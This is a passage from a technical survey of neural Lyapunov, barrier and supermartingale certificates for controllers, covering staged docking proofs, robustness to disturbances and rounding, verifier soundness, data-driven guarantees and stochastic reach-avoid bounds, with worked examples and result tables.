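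The unsafe sets have to be nested, so an inner stage is at least as strict as the stages around it. In the stage for [−3, 3], every position beyond 4 metres along either axis is unsafe, while the stage for [−5, 5] allows up to 6 metres. Every stage enforces the speed limit.

A switching rule starts with the controller for the smallest square that contains the spacecraft's starting position. When the spacecraft reaches that stage's goal, the rule switches to the controller one stage inward. With squares of 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 metres, a spacecraft at rest at (10, 0) starts under π₄. As soon as V₃ ≤ β, the rule switches to π₃, and so on until π₀ docks the spacecraft.

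The proof is by induction on the stages. V₀ proves that π₀ docks safely from every safe state with V₀ ≤ β. The induction hypothesis is that the controllers up to πᵢ₋₁ dock safely from every state in the goal of stage i. Vᵢ proves that πᵢ brings the spacecraft to such a state in a finite number of steps, without passing through an unsafe state. From there the inner controllers dock it safely, so the claim holds for stage i as well.

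Switching between controllers can make a system unstable even if each controller is stable alone. That can't happen here because the rule only allows inward switches, so a chain of five controllers can switch at most four times.

A stage's goal could be made even larger by including the goals of all earlier stages. But every extra stage would then add another network to the verifier's query, and Mandal and colleagues found that this quickly requires too much computation. With their definition, each query contains only one earlier certificate, however long the chain is.

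They make sure the training data includes enough starting states outside the new goal, to stop training from simply raising Vᵢ above β almost everywhere.

### What the chain achieved

With two stages, all five attempts at [−4, 4] succeeded, whereas every attempt with a single filtered certificate had timed out. The longest chain has five stages and covers [−11, 11]. The times below are calculated from the running totals reported by Mandal and colleagues and count only successful runs.

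| Stage | Starting square | Fastest run | Average run | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [−3, 3] | 61 min | 111 min | 2 of 5 |
| 2 | [−5, 5] | 48 min | 118 min | 5 of 5 |
| 3 | [−7, 7] | 44 min | 61 min | 5 of 5 |
| 4 | [−9, 9] | 63 min | 114 min | 5 of 5 |
| 5 | [−11, 11] | 129 min | 249 min | 5 of 5 |

The paper's figure of about 5.7 hours is the sum of the fastest run times at each stage. Reaching it requires starting five runs at every stage and continuing with whichever finishes first, which uses about 29 machine-hours. The average run times add up to 10.9 hours, not counting the three first-stage runs that failed.

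People also chose the intermediate squares by hand, and the choice greatly affects how long the chain takes. A chain to [−6, 6] through 3, 4 and 5 metres took 2.7 hours, again counting the fastest runs. Adding a 2-metre square at the start raised the time to 5.2 hours. The paper leaves finding a good method for choosing the squares to future work.

The chain certified a region that a single certificate could not, with small networks and fewer failures. But every stage still has four state variables, and the last stage took twice as long as any before it. The original benchmark starts the spacecraft up to 150 metres away. Covering that distance at two metres per stage would take about 70 more stages, and the time per stage could keep rising.

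The chain also raises the upper bound on arrival time, because the bound of 110 million steps now applies to each stage. At one second per step, the bound for five stages is about 17 years, and it still assumes that V is never below −10. The companion paper finds a valid lower bound on V by using Marabou to search repeatedly for a state with a lower V until there is none.

A certificate whose value falls by a fixed fraction per step gives much better bounds. For example, if V loses 5% per step, it falls by a factor of 10,000 within 180 steps. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) uses this kind of certificate for docking, with the same kind of orbital equations and one-second steps, and aims to minimise the guaranteed docking time. The proof also covers staying docked. The task is easier, though, because the starting points are only 1.1 to 1.3 metres from the target and the thrust has no limit.

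*Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems* (2026) addresses docking problems with more state variables. It trains a network to estimate which states the spacecraft can dock safely from, but leaves verifying that network to future work.

### Splitting by vehicle

Splitting a system of many similar machines by machine instead of by region does reduce the dimension of each check. In *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026) give each machine its own Lyapunov function, which depends only on that machine's state, and its own barrier function, which also depends on its neighbours.

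A machine's Lyapunov function may rise for a while if its neighbours disturb it. In continuous time, two machines could satisfy

dV₁/dt ≤ −2V₁ + V₂

dV₂/dt ≤ V₁ − 2V₂.

V₁ can rise while V₂ is more than twice V₁, but adding the two lines shows that V₁ + V₂ falls at a rate of at least V₁ + V₂. For more machines, the proof similarly uses a weighted sum.

They tested this on platoons, lines of vehicles that follow a leader. Each vehicle has two state variables, its speed and its distance to the vehicle in front. Marabou checks a discrete-time version, with margins for the size of the time step and for the networks that approximate the dynamics. The second margin comes from the largest error on a grid of test points, so a larger error between those points could invalidate the guarantee.

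Training and verifying a platoon of three vehicles took 37 minutes, and a platoon of six took two hours. With 30 vehicles, the program did not finish in the time allowed. Zhou and colleagues reused the networks trained for three vehicles in platoons of 30 and 300, with no extra computing time. A platoon of 300 has 600 state variables, far more than any other system described here.

But their theorem does not support that step as they state it. It requires a one-to-one map from the vehicles of the new system to those of the certified one, so the new system can't be larger. The gap is more than a technicality. Suppose every vehicle in a line satisfies

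dVᵢ/dt ≤ −1.5Vᵢ + Vᵢ₋₁ + Vᵢ₊₁,

leaving out any neighbour that doesn't exist. For three vehicles, these inequalities prove stability. For four they don't, because they allow all the Vᵢ to grow together at a rate of about 12%, although every vehicle satisfies the same local condition as before.

Reuse would be sound if each vehicle's inequality involved only itself and the vehicles ahead of it. The first vehicle behind the leader would then converge on its own, the second would converge once the first had, and so on down a platoon of any length.

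## Does the guarantee hold when the model is not exact?

Suppose the real pendulum's weight is 1.1 kg instead of the 1 kg in the model. The motor's torque is capped at 5 newton metres, so it can hold a 1 kg weight still up to about 31 degrees from upright, but a 1.1 kg weight only up to about 28. The region certified for the 1 kg model might correctly include being at rest at 29 degrees, but the real pendulum would fall from there.

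Most of the gaps between a proof and a machine have a formal remedy:

| Gap | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The equations are slightly wrong | Bound the error and treat it as a disturbance |
| Wind or another disturbance moves the state | Require V to fall at every possible next state |
| The machine becomes unsafe between two time steps | Bound how far it can move within a step |
| The verifier rounds its numbers | Round every bound in the cautious direction |
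| The deployed network rounds its numbers | Bound the rounding error and treat it as a disturbance |
| The verifier has a bug, or checked a different network | Have a separate program check the proof |
| Nobody knows the equations | Only a statistical guarantee, unless some bound on the dynamics is known |

The same method covers errors in the equations and outside disturbances. At full torque, the heavier weight makes the modelled acceleration wrong by about 5 − 5/1.1 = 0.45 radians per second squared. After a step of 0.01 seconds, the predicted speed is wrong by 0.0045 radians per second. A gust of wind could cause the same shift, and the proof requires only a limit on how large the shift can be.

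### Requiring a decrease at every possible next state

Suppose a disturbance can move the next state by up to δ. For the reach-while-avoid task, Wang, Wu and Singh (2026), in *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, strengthen the decrease condition to

V(x) − V(y) ≥ ε for every y within δ of g(x),

at every non-goal state x with V(x) ≤ β. The actual next state is always one of these y, so V falls by at least ε at each step, and the earlier proof of safety and arrival still works. The disturbance may differ from step to step, and an opponent may even choose it to do the most harm.

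A Lipschitz constant L of V gives a shortcut. V(y) can exceed V(g(x)) by at most Lδ, so if V falls by at least ε without disturbances, then

V(y) ≤ V(g(x)) + Lδ ≤ V(x) − ε + Lδ.

V still falls as long as δ is less than ε/L.

In the earlier example with g(x) = 0.8x, V(x) = |x| and the goal |x| ≤ 1, V falls by at least ε = 0.2 per step outside the goal, and L = 1. The system therefore tolerates any disturbance below 0.2. With δ = 0.15, V is guaranteed to fall by at least 0.05 per step, so the bound on arrival time rises from 15 steps to 60, while the true worst case rises from 5 steps to 10. With δ = 0.2, a disturbance that always pushes outward keeps the state above 1 forever, so the shortcut gives the exact limit in this example.

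The shortcut can underestimate the tolerance. The logarithmic V from the same example falls by 1 per step and has a slope of up to 5.6, so the shortcut guarantees a tolerance of only 0.179. A direct check of every possible next state proves that the guarantee also holds with this V for any model error below 0.2. Multiplying V by a constant doesn't change the shortcut's result, because it scales ε and L by the same factor.

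For a ReLU network, a valid L is the product of the layers' spectral norms, where a layer's spectral norm is the most its matrix can stretch a vector. This product is often much larger than the network's steepest actual slope. In their pendulum experiment, Wang and colleagues used ε = 0.005 and kept the product at 3 or below. Their δ limits each coordinate separately, so with two coordinates the state can move a distance of up to √2 δ. This makes L = 3√2 ≈ 4.24, and the guaranteed tolerance ε/L is about 0.0012. The verifier Marabou proved a tolerance of 0.0084 by checking the stronger condition directly. For docking, with ε = 0.01, a product of at most 1 and four coordinates, ε/L is 0.005, while the direct check gives 0.0172.

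The shortcut also requires V to have a Lipschitz constant. Wang and colleagues use a filtered certificate like the one in the original docking study, so V jumps at the edges of the goal and the unsafe set. A disturbance that carries the state across one of those edges can change V by much more than Lδ, so the direct check is better evidence.

### Three ways to train for disturbances

Wang and colleagues compare ordinary counterexample-guided training with three variants:

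- Adversarial training uses gradient search to look for the worst next state within δ of g(x), and penalises V if it doesn't fall enough there. The search may miss the true worst state.
- Margin training requires V to fall by ε + Lδ at each sampled state, which leaves room for any disturbance up to δ.
- Lipschitz regularisation leaves the decrease condition alone and penalises the product of spectral norms when it exceeds a limit. The experimenters search for the lowest limit at which training still succeeds.

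The pendulum starts within 0.3 radians of upright, moving at up to 0.3 radians per second, and must get within 0.2 radians of upright with a speed of at most 0.2 radians per second. The docking task uses the same orbital equations as the original study, but limits speed to 0.5 metres per second along each axis, regardless of distance. The spacecraft starts at rest within 1 metre of the target along each axis. The table gives the largest disturbance for which Marabou proved the conditions, both in the main experiment and averaged over five repeated runs.

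| Training | Pendulum, main | Pendulum, average | Docking, main | Docking, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0015 | 0.0042 | 0.0094 | 0.0086 |
| Adversarial | 0.0078 | 0.0081 | 0.0131 | 0.0124 |
| Margin | 0.0033 | 0.0062 | 0.0156 | 0.0154 |
| Lipschitz regularisation | 0.0084 | 0.0072 | 0.0172 | 0.0163 |

The rise from 0.0015 to 0.0084 on the pendulum is due in large part to an unusually poor baseline. In the repeated runs, the best method on each task nearly doubled the tolerance, and on the pendulum that method was adversarial training.

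For docking, a tolerance of 0.0172 means the guarantee holds even if, every second, a disturbance shifts the spacecraft by up to 1.7 centimetres and changes its speed by up to 1.7 centimetres per second along each axis. Full thrust changes the speed by about 8.3 centimetres per second in that time, so the guarantee covers an unexpected push about a fifth as strong as the spacecraft's own thrusters.

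Wang and colleagues also simulated each controller from 10,000 random starting states, using an attack to generate disturbances meant to keep V high. A run succeeded if it reached the goal safely within 200 steps.

| Training | Pendulum, 0.008 | Pendulum, 0.01 | Docking, 0.03 | Docking, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41% | 39% | 41% | 34% |
| Adversarial | 100% | 89% | 51% | 17% |
| Margin | 68% | 69% | 100% | 86% |
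| Lipschitz regularisation | 100% | 70% | 100% | 83% |

Every controller, including the ordinary ones, succeeded every time under random disturbances of up to 0.05, so a test with random noise would not have shown the differences between them.

Wang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training doesn't generalize to disturbances larger than those used in training. The docking results support this, since adversarial training did worse than ordinary training at a disturbance level of 0.05. On the pendulum, however, it did best at 0.01, twice the level used in training.

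Training fails if the Lipschitz limit is too low. On docking, it succeeded with a limit of 1 but not within 12 hours with a limit of 0.8. The paper names its focus on disturbances to the state as its main limitation, and leaves errors in the dynamics, the sensors and the controller's output to future work. The theorem covers any such error that moves the next state by less than δ, but applying it requires a bound on that movement. For instance, a sensor error changes the network's output, and a steep network can amplify the error.

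### Disturbances that never stop

If a gust can push the pendulum at any time, it never settles exactly upright. The most a Lyapunov function can then prove is that the pendulum stays close. Li and colleagues give a theorem for this in their tutorial. Let w be the disturbance, and let ψ(w) bound how much it can add to V in one step:

V(f(x, π(x), w)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w).

Suppose ψ(w) is never more than v, and every next state lies in the checked box. If V(x) ≤ ρ, the next value is at most (1 − κ)ρ + v, which is no more than ρ as long as v/κ ≤ ρ. The part of the sublevel set inside the box is then forward invariant whatever the disturbance does. Applying the inequality repeatedly gives

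V(xₜ) ≤ (1 − κ)ᵗ V(x₀) + v/κ,

so V ends up near v/κ or below it. α,β-CROWN can check the condition over states and disturbances together, but each component of w adds a dimension to the box.

The linear system that moves (a, b) to (0.5a + b, 0.5b) has the certificate V = |a| + 3|b|, with κ = 1/6. If a disturbance can shift each coordinate by 0.05, it adds at most 0.05 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.2 to V. V therefore settles to about 1.2 or less. The true worst case is 0.6, reached at a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, so the bound is twice as large as necessary.

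Full convergence is still possible if the error shrinks with the state. In the linear example, suppose the model's error in each coordinate is at most a fraction c of the larger of |a| and |b|. The error then adds at most 4c·V(x) to V, so V still falls at every step if c is below 1/24, or about 4%. The heavier pendulum is similar, because its error comes mainly from the torque and disappears when the pendulum is upright and at rest. Treating this error as a constant disturbance of 0.0045 would ignore the fact that it shrinks near that state.

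*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (July 2026) covers continuous-time systems and allows the bound on the disturbance to depend on the state. It requires V to decrease even under the worst disturbance within that bound, everywhere outside a small ball around the equilibrium. Trajectories then end up near the equilibrium and stay there, though they need not reach it. The method was tested in simulation on six systems, including a cart-pole, a planar drone and a robot arm.

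For barrier functions, *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) considers a certificate that belongs to a simplified model with a bounded error. If the error is at most δ and h has Lipschitz constant L, the real system satisfies only

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x) − Lδ.

The set where h ≥ 0 may no longer be invariant. The slightly larger set where h ≥ −Lδ/γ is still invariant if the inequality holds throughout it. With γ = 0.2 and Lδ = 0.01, h cannot fall below −0.05, so the system is safe if every unsafe state has h below −0.05. Shakhesi and colleagues instead include the margin in the training condition, which keeps the original set invariant.

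### Between two time steps

The robot that could pass through a wall between steps moves 2 metres per step, so it is always within 1 metre of its position at the start or end of the step. Treating the wall as 1 metre thicker on each side is therefore enough to keep the robot from passing through it. More generally, if the state always stays within r of its value at the start or end of the step, and h has Lipschitz constant L, then h ≥ Lr at both ends implies h ≥ 0 throughout the step. Taking ten times as many steps per second reduces the robot's margin to 10 centimetres, but the controller then has to compute its actions ten times as fast.

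Some properties need almost no margin. During one step of the docking task the thrust is constant, so the velocity follows a nearly straight line. Speed along a straight line is highest at one of its ends, and the proof already checks both. *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control* (2025) is part of a larger body of work on barrier functions for controllers that act only at sampling times.

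### Rounding errors and bugs

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so in the common single-precision format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216. A verifier can round its lower bounds down and its upper bounds up so that they remain valid for the network as a mathematical function. But the deployed program also rounds, often in a different order. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that a verifier can be sound for the mathematical network but unsound for the deployed one. They also built networks whose behavior depends on the computer that runs them, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks.

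Rounding matters much less when nobody has tampered with the network. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, studied certificates that an image classifier's answer stays the same under small changes to the image. For three ordinary single-precision networks, he found false certificates only for changes of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search at the sizes people normally certify found none. But someone who controlled the network's weights could make rounding errors large enough to invalidate certificates at those sizes too.

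A larger Lipschitz constant cannot cover these errors, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount no matter how close two inputs are. Murray therefore bounds the rounding error separately and adds it to the Lipschitz bound. The same method would work for a controller. If rounding changes the pendulum's torque by at most 0.00001 newton metres, the next speed changes by at most 0.0000001 radians per second, far less than the disturbances in the experiments above.

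A very small margin can still cause problems. The original docking study required V to fall by only 10⁻⁷ per step, at values of V up to 1. Single-precision numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so a verifier using them could barely detect this decrease. With L = 2, the shortcut would guarantee a tolerance of only 5 × 10⁻⁸.

Verifiers can also have bugs. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained 26 classifiers with a total of 206 counterexamples that the usual gradient searches miss. If a verifier reports a proof for one of these cases, it must be wrong. The benchmark exposed bugs in the verifiers α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the field's main competition now includes a version of the benchmark. These bugs are a good reason to check an important control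 certificate with a second verifier, though they don't mean that published certificates are false.

The verifier may also have checked a different network from the one that runs. It usually receives an exported copy, and the conversion can change how the network handles its inputs or its arithmetic, as George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) point out in *TorchLean*. Their system uses a single definition of the network, written in the proof-checking language Lean, for both running and verifying it. An outside verifier can still do the hard search, but Lean checks the result against that definition. The proof does not cover the fast code for graphics processors. Similarly, a proof checker has verified the theory in Murray's work, but not the Python program used in the experiments.

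### Learning a certificate without equations

The remedies for wrong equations require a δ known to be at least as large as the model's error. Tests may miss the largest error, and some machines have no usable equations to test. *Data-driven certificate synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2026) uses only recorded trajectories. The method draws N starting states at random, runs the system from each for a fixed number of steps, and trains V until it satisfies its conditions along every trajectory. The scenario approach, a branch of statistics, then bounds how often V will violate those conditions on a new trajectory.

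The guarantee involves two probabilities, the risk and the confidence. The risk is the chance that a new trajectory, from a starting state drawn the same way, violates the conditions. The confidence is the chance that the recorded sample was representative enough for the bound on the risk to be correct. In most of the experiments, the confidence was 99.999%.

A risk bound of 2% means that up to 2% of starting states may fail every time, not that each run has a 2% chance of failing. These systems have no randomness, so a given starting state either always works or always fails. The bound holds only for the same mix of starting states as the recordings, and for no more steps than they contain. Over 100 steps, V may rise slightly at each step, provided the total rise is too small for the system to reach an unsafe state.

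The bound depends on how many trajectories determine V. Suppose the algorithm would produce the same V from just 10 of its 1,001 trajectories. The chance that the last one drawn is among those 10 is about 1%, so a new trajectory probably won't require a different V. The guaranteed bound is higher than 1% because it has to hold with 99.999% confidence.

With 1,000 trajectories of a system with two state variables, Rickard and colleagues obtained average risk bounds of 2.6% for reaching a goal, 5.2% for safety and 3.7% for both. They found no violations in fresh trajectories. Simply checking whether the 1,000 runs had succeeded, without any certificate, gave a bound of 1.8%. This comes from solving

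(1 − r)ᴺ = q/N

for the risk r, where q = 0.00001 is the allowed chance of an unrepresentative sample. The direct check took 7 seconds or less, while training the certificates took between two and six hours. By the same formula, a risk of one in 10,000 would take about 240,000 successful runs.

If an engineer wants only the guarantee, direct testing is therefore the better choice. Rickard and colleagues value the certificate because it could later help design a controller. The certificate's bound can also be very loose. In one system where some trajectories were unsafe, the certificate gave a risk bound of 38.8% and direct testing gave one of 4.2%, while the observed failure rate was 1.1%.

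Guaranteeing safety from every starting state takes more data and more knowledge of the system than bounding the risk. For a motor with two state variables, an earlier method by Nejati and colleagues needed 257,149 samples to prove, with 99% confidence, that the system is always safe. Rickard and colleagues used 1,000 trajectories to bound the risk at 1% with the same confidence. The earlier method also needs Lipschitz constants, and the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues, 2025) gives a deterministic guarantee by building barrier functions from sampled single steps and using the Lipschitz continuity of the dynamics to cover the states in between.

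### Is an unverified certificate worth having?

The main argument for using a learned certificate without a full proof is that it scales to systems with many state variables. Rickard and colleagues trained one for a system with eight state variables in 0.27 seconds, with a risk bound of 1.9%. The task was easy because the starting states and the unsafe states lay far apart, but dividing an eight-dimensional box into small pieces can take hours even for a good verifier. For systems with known random noise, *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) likewise recommends sampling rather than bounding every region when there are many state variables, although this leaves a small chance of violation.

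The argument against relying on samples is that violations often remain at states that were not sampled. Wang and colleagues called the verifier only after the training loss had reached exactly zero. In their follow-up docking experiments, every successful run still needed three to nine rounds of training and verification, so the first certificate in each run was wrong even though it satisfied its conditions at every sample.

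*Safe Beyond the Horizon* (2025) reports that many works combining barrier functions with predictive control propose functions that satisfy only the easier of the two required conditions. They don't show that a suitable action always exists, which is much harder to ensure in discrete time but necessary for the safety guarantee.

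## What can be proved when the system is random?

A robot has to cross a slippery floor to reach its charging dock. At each step it moves one metre closer with probability 0.8, but with probability 0.2 its wheels slip and it moves one metre further away. It starts 1 metre from the dock, and a staircase begins 6 metres from the dock. Five slips in a row at the start would send the robot down the stairs, so no certificate can prove that it always docks safely. But this happens only about once in 3,000 runs, and an engineer might accept a risk of roughly that size.

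If the noise has a known distribution, a certificate can put a limit on the risk. The certificate may rise after some steps as long as it falls on average. Let x be the robot's distance from the dock in metres, and let V(x) = 3^(x−1). A good step divides V by 3 and a slip multiplies it by 3, so the expected next value is

0.8 · V/3 + 0.2 · 3V ≈ 0.87V.

V is 1 at the start and 243 at the stairs, so the robot reaches the stairs before the dock in at most 1 run in 243, or 0.41%.

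### Why an average fall is enough

The proof uses supermartingales, which are random quantities whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, is never above their present value. A gambler's money is a supermartingale if every bet is fair or unfavourable.

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, turned this into a certificate for reaching a goal without entering an unsafe set. Let w be the noise in one step, and let p be the required probability of success. V has to satisfy:

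V(x) ≥ 0 at every state

V(x) ≤ 1 at every starting state

V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state

E[V(f(x, π(x), w))] ≤ V(x) − ε at every non-goal state with V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − p)

E means the average over the noise, and ε is a fixed positive number. For p = 99%, V must be at least 100 at every unsafe state.

Success then has a probability of at least 99% because at most 1% of runs can reach V ≥ 100 before the goal. V falls on average until a run reaches one or the other, so its expected value at that point is at most 1, the most it can be at the start. If more than 1% of runs reached V ≥ 100 first, those runs alone would contribute more than 1 to that expected value. The other runs couldn't offset this because V is never negative.

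Every other run reaches the goal, apart from a set with probability zero. Each step lowers the expected value of V by at least ε, and V can't go below zero, so runs take at most 1/ε steps on average before they stop. For the robot, the smallest expected decrease is 0.133, at 1 metre from the dock, so runs take at most 7.5 steps on average. The true average is about 1.7.

The bound on the robot's risk of falling is also loose, at 0.41% when the true risk is 0.073%. Replacing the 3 in V with 3.9 lowers the bound to 0.11%. Replacing it with 4 would lower the bound to 1 in 1,024, but V would then stay constant on average, so it would no longer prove that the robot arrives.

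This certificate can't prove a probability of exactly 100% when there are unsafe states, because V would have to be infinite there. Its guarantee also weakens when a run goes badly. In a system without noise, a state with a low V can never reach one with a high V. Here, if the robot has slipped to 5 metres from the dock, V is 81, and the certificate limits the remaining risk only to 81/243, or a third, while the true figure is 25%. An operator could therefore use V to keep a running upper bound on the remaining risk. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) concerns this kind of monitoring.

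### Computing the average

A verifier now has to check an average over all possible noise, but the average output of a neural network has no simple formula, and simulating many noise values gives only an estimate. *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) instead divides the range of the noise into cells. It uses interval arithmetic to compute an upper bound on V over each cell, then averages these bounds, weighted by the probability of each cell.

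For example, let V(y) = |y|, and suppose the next state y is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. The true average of V is 0.5. With two cells, one on each side of zero, the upper bound on V is 1 in both, so the computed average is 1. Four cells give 0.75 and twenty give 0.55. More cells always make the computed average more accurate here, but the number needed grows exponentially with the number of noise variables.

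### Filling the gaps between grid points

This calculation covers only one state, but the condition must hold at infinitely many. Both papers check the condition on a grid of states and use Lipschitz constants to extend the result to the states in between.

Let L_f, L_π and L_V be such constants for the dynamics, the controller and V. Moving the state by τ changes the action by at most L_π τ, so the next state moves by at most L_f(1 + L_π)τ. The expected next value of V then changes by at most L_V times that, and V at the present state changes by at most L_V τ. Together these changes come to at most Kτ, where

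K = L_V (L_f (1 + L_π) + 1).

If every state is within τ of a grid point, it is enough to check at each grid point that V falls on average by more than Kτ.

A loose bound on K increases the number of grid points needed. Suppose V falls by just over 0.1 on average at every grid point. If K is 10, a τ of 0.01 is small enough. If the program can only prove that K is at most 100, τ has to be 0.001, which requires 100 times as many grid points with two state variables and 10,000 times as many with four.

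High probabilities make K large even when the program computes it exactly. For p = 99.9999%, V has to rise from at most 1 at the starting states to at least a million at the unsafe ones. If the two sets are a distance of 1 apart, L_V is at least 999,999. But V can't fall by more than 1 from a starting state, because it is never negative. So τ has to be about a millionth or less near the starting states. A uniform grid that fine would need about 500 billion points to cover a square with sides of length 1.

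### The first results

Lechner and colleagues used these ideas in 2021 to prove stability with probability 1. They had no unsafe set, so V only had to be non-negative and fall by at least ε on average outside a target region. They tested the method on a linear system with limited control and on a pendulum with random disturbances, both with two state variables. They proved that if the absolute values of the two variables add up to at most 0.5 at the start, the system reaches the region where this sum is at most 0.2. The grid spacing was 0.002 for the linear system and 0.01 for the pendulum. They assumed, rather than proved, that the system then stays in the target region.

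They also showed that the chance of still being outside the target after t steps is at most V(x₀)/(εt). If each step moves the state by only a limited amount, this chance eventually shrinks exponentially with t. These bounds limit the chance of missing a deadline, but they don't guarantee that every run reaches the target within any fixed number of steps.

In 2022, Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti (2022), in *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions*, asked only for safety over a fixed number of steps H. Their barrier function B is non-negative everywhere, at most a at the starting states and at least 1 at the unsafe ones, and it may rise by up to b per step on average. After H steps its expected value is at most a + bH, so the system stays safe throughout with probability at least

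1 − (a + bH).

With a = 0.01 and b = 0.001, this guarantees 94% over 50 steps but nothing at all over 990.

One good reason to limit the time is that some noise, such as normally distributed noise, can produce a disturbance of any size, so a system that runs forever will eventually become unsafe. If the chance of becoming unsafe is at least one in a million at every step, a machine that takes 100 steps per second has less than a 0.01% chance of staying safe for 28 hours. A reach-avoid task can avoid this problem because it ends when the system reaches the goal.

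Mathiesen and colleagues used bound propagation instead of Lipschitz constants, and also included the resulting bounds in the training loss. They used their network to certify a safety probability of 87% for a vehicle model. A method based on sums of squares either gave 0% or ran out of computing resources.

Later that year, Žikelić and colleagues trained the controller and the reach-avoid certificate together, with no limit on the number of steps. They used three systems with two state variables each and raised p until training could no longer succeed within three hours. The highest probabilities were 93.3% for a linear system with limited control, 92.1% for a pendulum, and 90.4% for an agent that had to get past two obstacles. For comparison, they trained certificates without the unsafe set and then calculated the probability each one implied. This approach gave 83.4% for the linear system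 and 47.9% for the pendulum, and failed on the third task.

Another of their experiments started from controllers with a fifth as much initial training. No certificate passed while the controller stayed fixed. When training could also change the controller, the linear system reached 96.7% and the obstacle task 80.9%, but the pendulum still failed. The linear system did better here than when it started from the well-trained controller, so these percentages probably depend as much on how the training went as on what the systems can do.

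### Taking the logarithm

A failure rate of 7% or 8% is far too high for most machines that could hurt someone. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, brought the certified rate down to one in a million by training a network to represent the logarithm of V. Call this network ℓ. It has to be at most 0 at the starting states and at least ln(1/(1 − p)) at the unsafe ones, which is only 13.8 for p = 99.9999%. The decrease condition becomes

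ln E[exp(ℓ(next state))] ≤ ℓ(x) − ε.

Any ℓ that satisfies these conditions gives an ordinary certificate V = exp(ℓ), so the guarantee is the same, but the verifier handles the gaps between grid points differently. If ℓ changes by at most 0.02 across a gap, V changes by at most about 2%. The ordinary check, by contrast, has to allow for the steepest slope V has anywhere, even at states where V is small and nearly flat.

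In an example from the paper, p is 99.99% and V is about 148 at one grid point. The logarithmic check reduces this to 145.5 to allow for the gap. The ordinary check would subtract 200, which leaves a negative number, so it can't succeed. To get 145.5, the ordinary check would need a grid more than 60 times finer along each axis.

Badings and colleagues also compute tighter Lipschitz constants. Take the small network

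ReLU(4a − b) + 2 ReLU(b − a).

The usual method multiplies one constant per layer. Changing a by 1 changes the inputs of the two units by 4 and 1, a total of 5, and the largest output weight is 2, so the bound on the change in output is 10. But the larger change goes to the unit with output weight 1. Multiplying each change by its own unit's output weight gives a bound of 4 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 6. Writing ReLU(z) as the average of z and |z| improves the bound further. In the z part, the two effects partly cancel and leave 4 − 2 = 2, while the bound for the |z| part is still 6. Their average is 4, which is the exact constant for this network.

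The table shows the highest probability that each method certified in at least eight of ten runs, with a limit of 30 minutes per run. The tests went no higher than 99.9999%. The last column gives the new method's average time at the probability shown.

| System | Variables | Ordinary certificate | Logarithm and tighter constants | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 99.9% | 99.9999% | 42 s |
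| Linear system, harder layout | 2 | none | 99.9999% | 175 s |
| Pendulum | 2 | 80% | 99.9999% | 137 s |
| Obstacle avoidance | 2 | 80% | 99.9999% | 137 s |
| Larger linear system | 3 | none at 90% or above | 99.9999% | 454 s |
| Planar robot | 3 | none | 99.99% | 400 s |

Proving a higher probability now takes little extra time. The pendulum took 77 seconds at 80% and 137 seconds at 99.9999%. The tighter constants alone reached only 90% on the pendulum, so most of the gain there comes from the logarithm. The planar robot needed both changes, since the logarithm alone failed even at 80%.

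The number of state variables still seriously limits the method. In preliminary tests on a system with four state variables, it reached 99.99% within 90 minutes in only five of ten runs. Training changes both the controller and the certificate, so the guarantee applies to the adjusted controller, not the one that reinforcement learning first produced.

Reinforcement learning may also provide a first guess at a certificate. Many of its algorithms estimate a value function, which is the total future reward the controller can expect from each state, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose the reward is 1 per step at the goal and 0 elsewhere, each step of delay reduces a reward by 1%, and the controller stays at the goal once it arrives. Outside the goal, the value is then 0.99 times the expected next value, so it rises by about 1% per step on average. Subtracting the value from 100, the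 highest possible total, gives a non-negative function that falls on average. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, prove a much more general version, which also covers tasks such as visiting a place infinitely often. It applies to properties that hold with probability 1, so it doesn't give bounds like 99%. Their experiments used small grid worlds in which they could solve for the values. For a continuous system, a trained network would only approximate the value function, and someone would still have to verify the resulting certificate.

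### Regions of attraction with a probability

With noise, the region of attraction also needs a probability. Su, De Sterck and Liu (2025), in *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems*, define the p-region as the set of starting states from which the system converges to the equilibrium with probability at least p. They work in continuous time, and their noise disappears at the equilibrium, as it must if the system is to settle there exactly. If V falls on average wherever it is between zero and c, a trajectory from x₀ stays in that region and converges with probability at least

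1 − V(x₀)/c.

The example system is the reversed Van der Pol oscillator with random disturbances proportional to the state. A quadratic V passed the check up to c = 2.3151. A network with three layers of 10 units, trained to cover more states, was then verified with dReal. The network gave a larger region than the quadratic function or sums of squares did. As in the noise-free case, the quadratic function is used near the equilibrium. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a bound for the whole trajectory.

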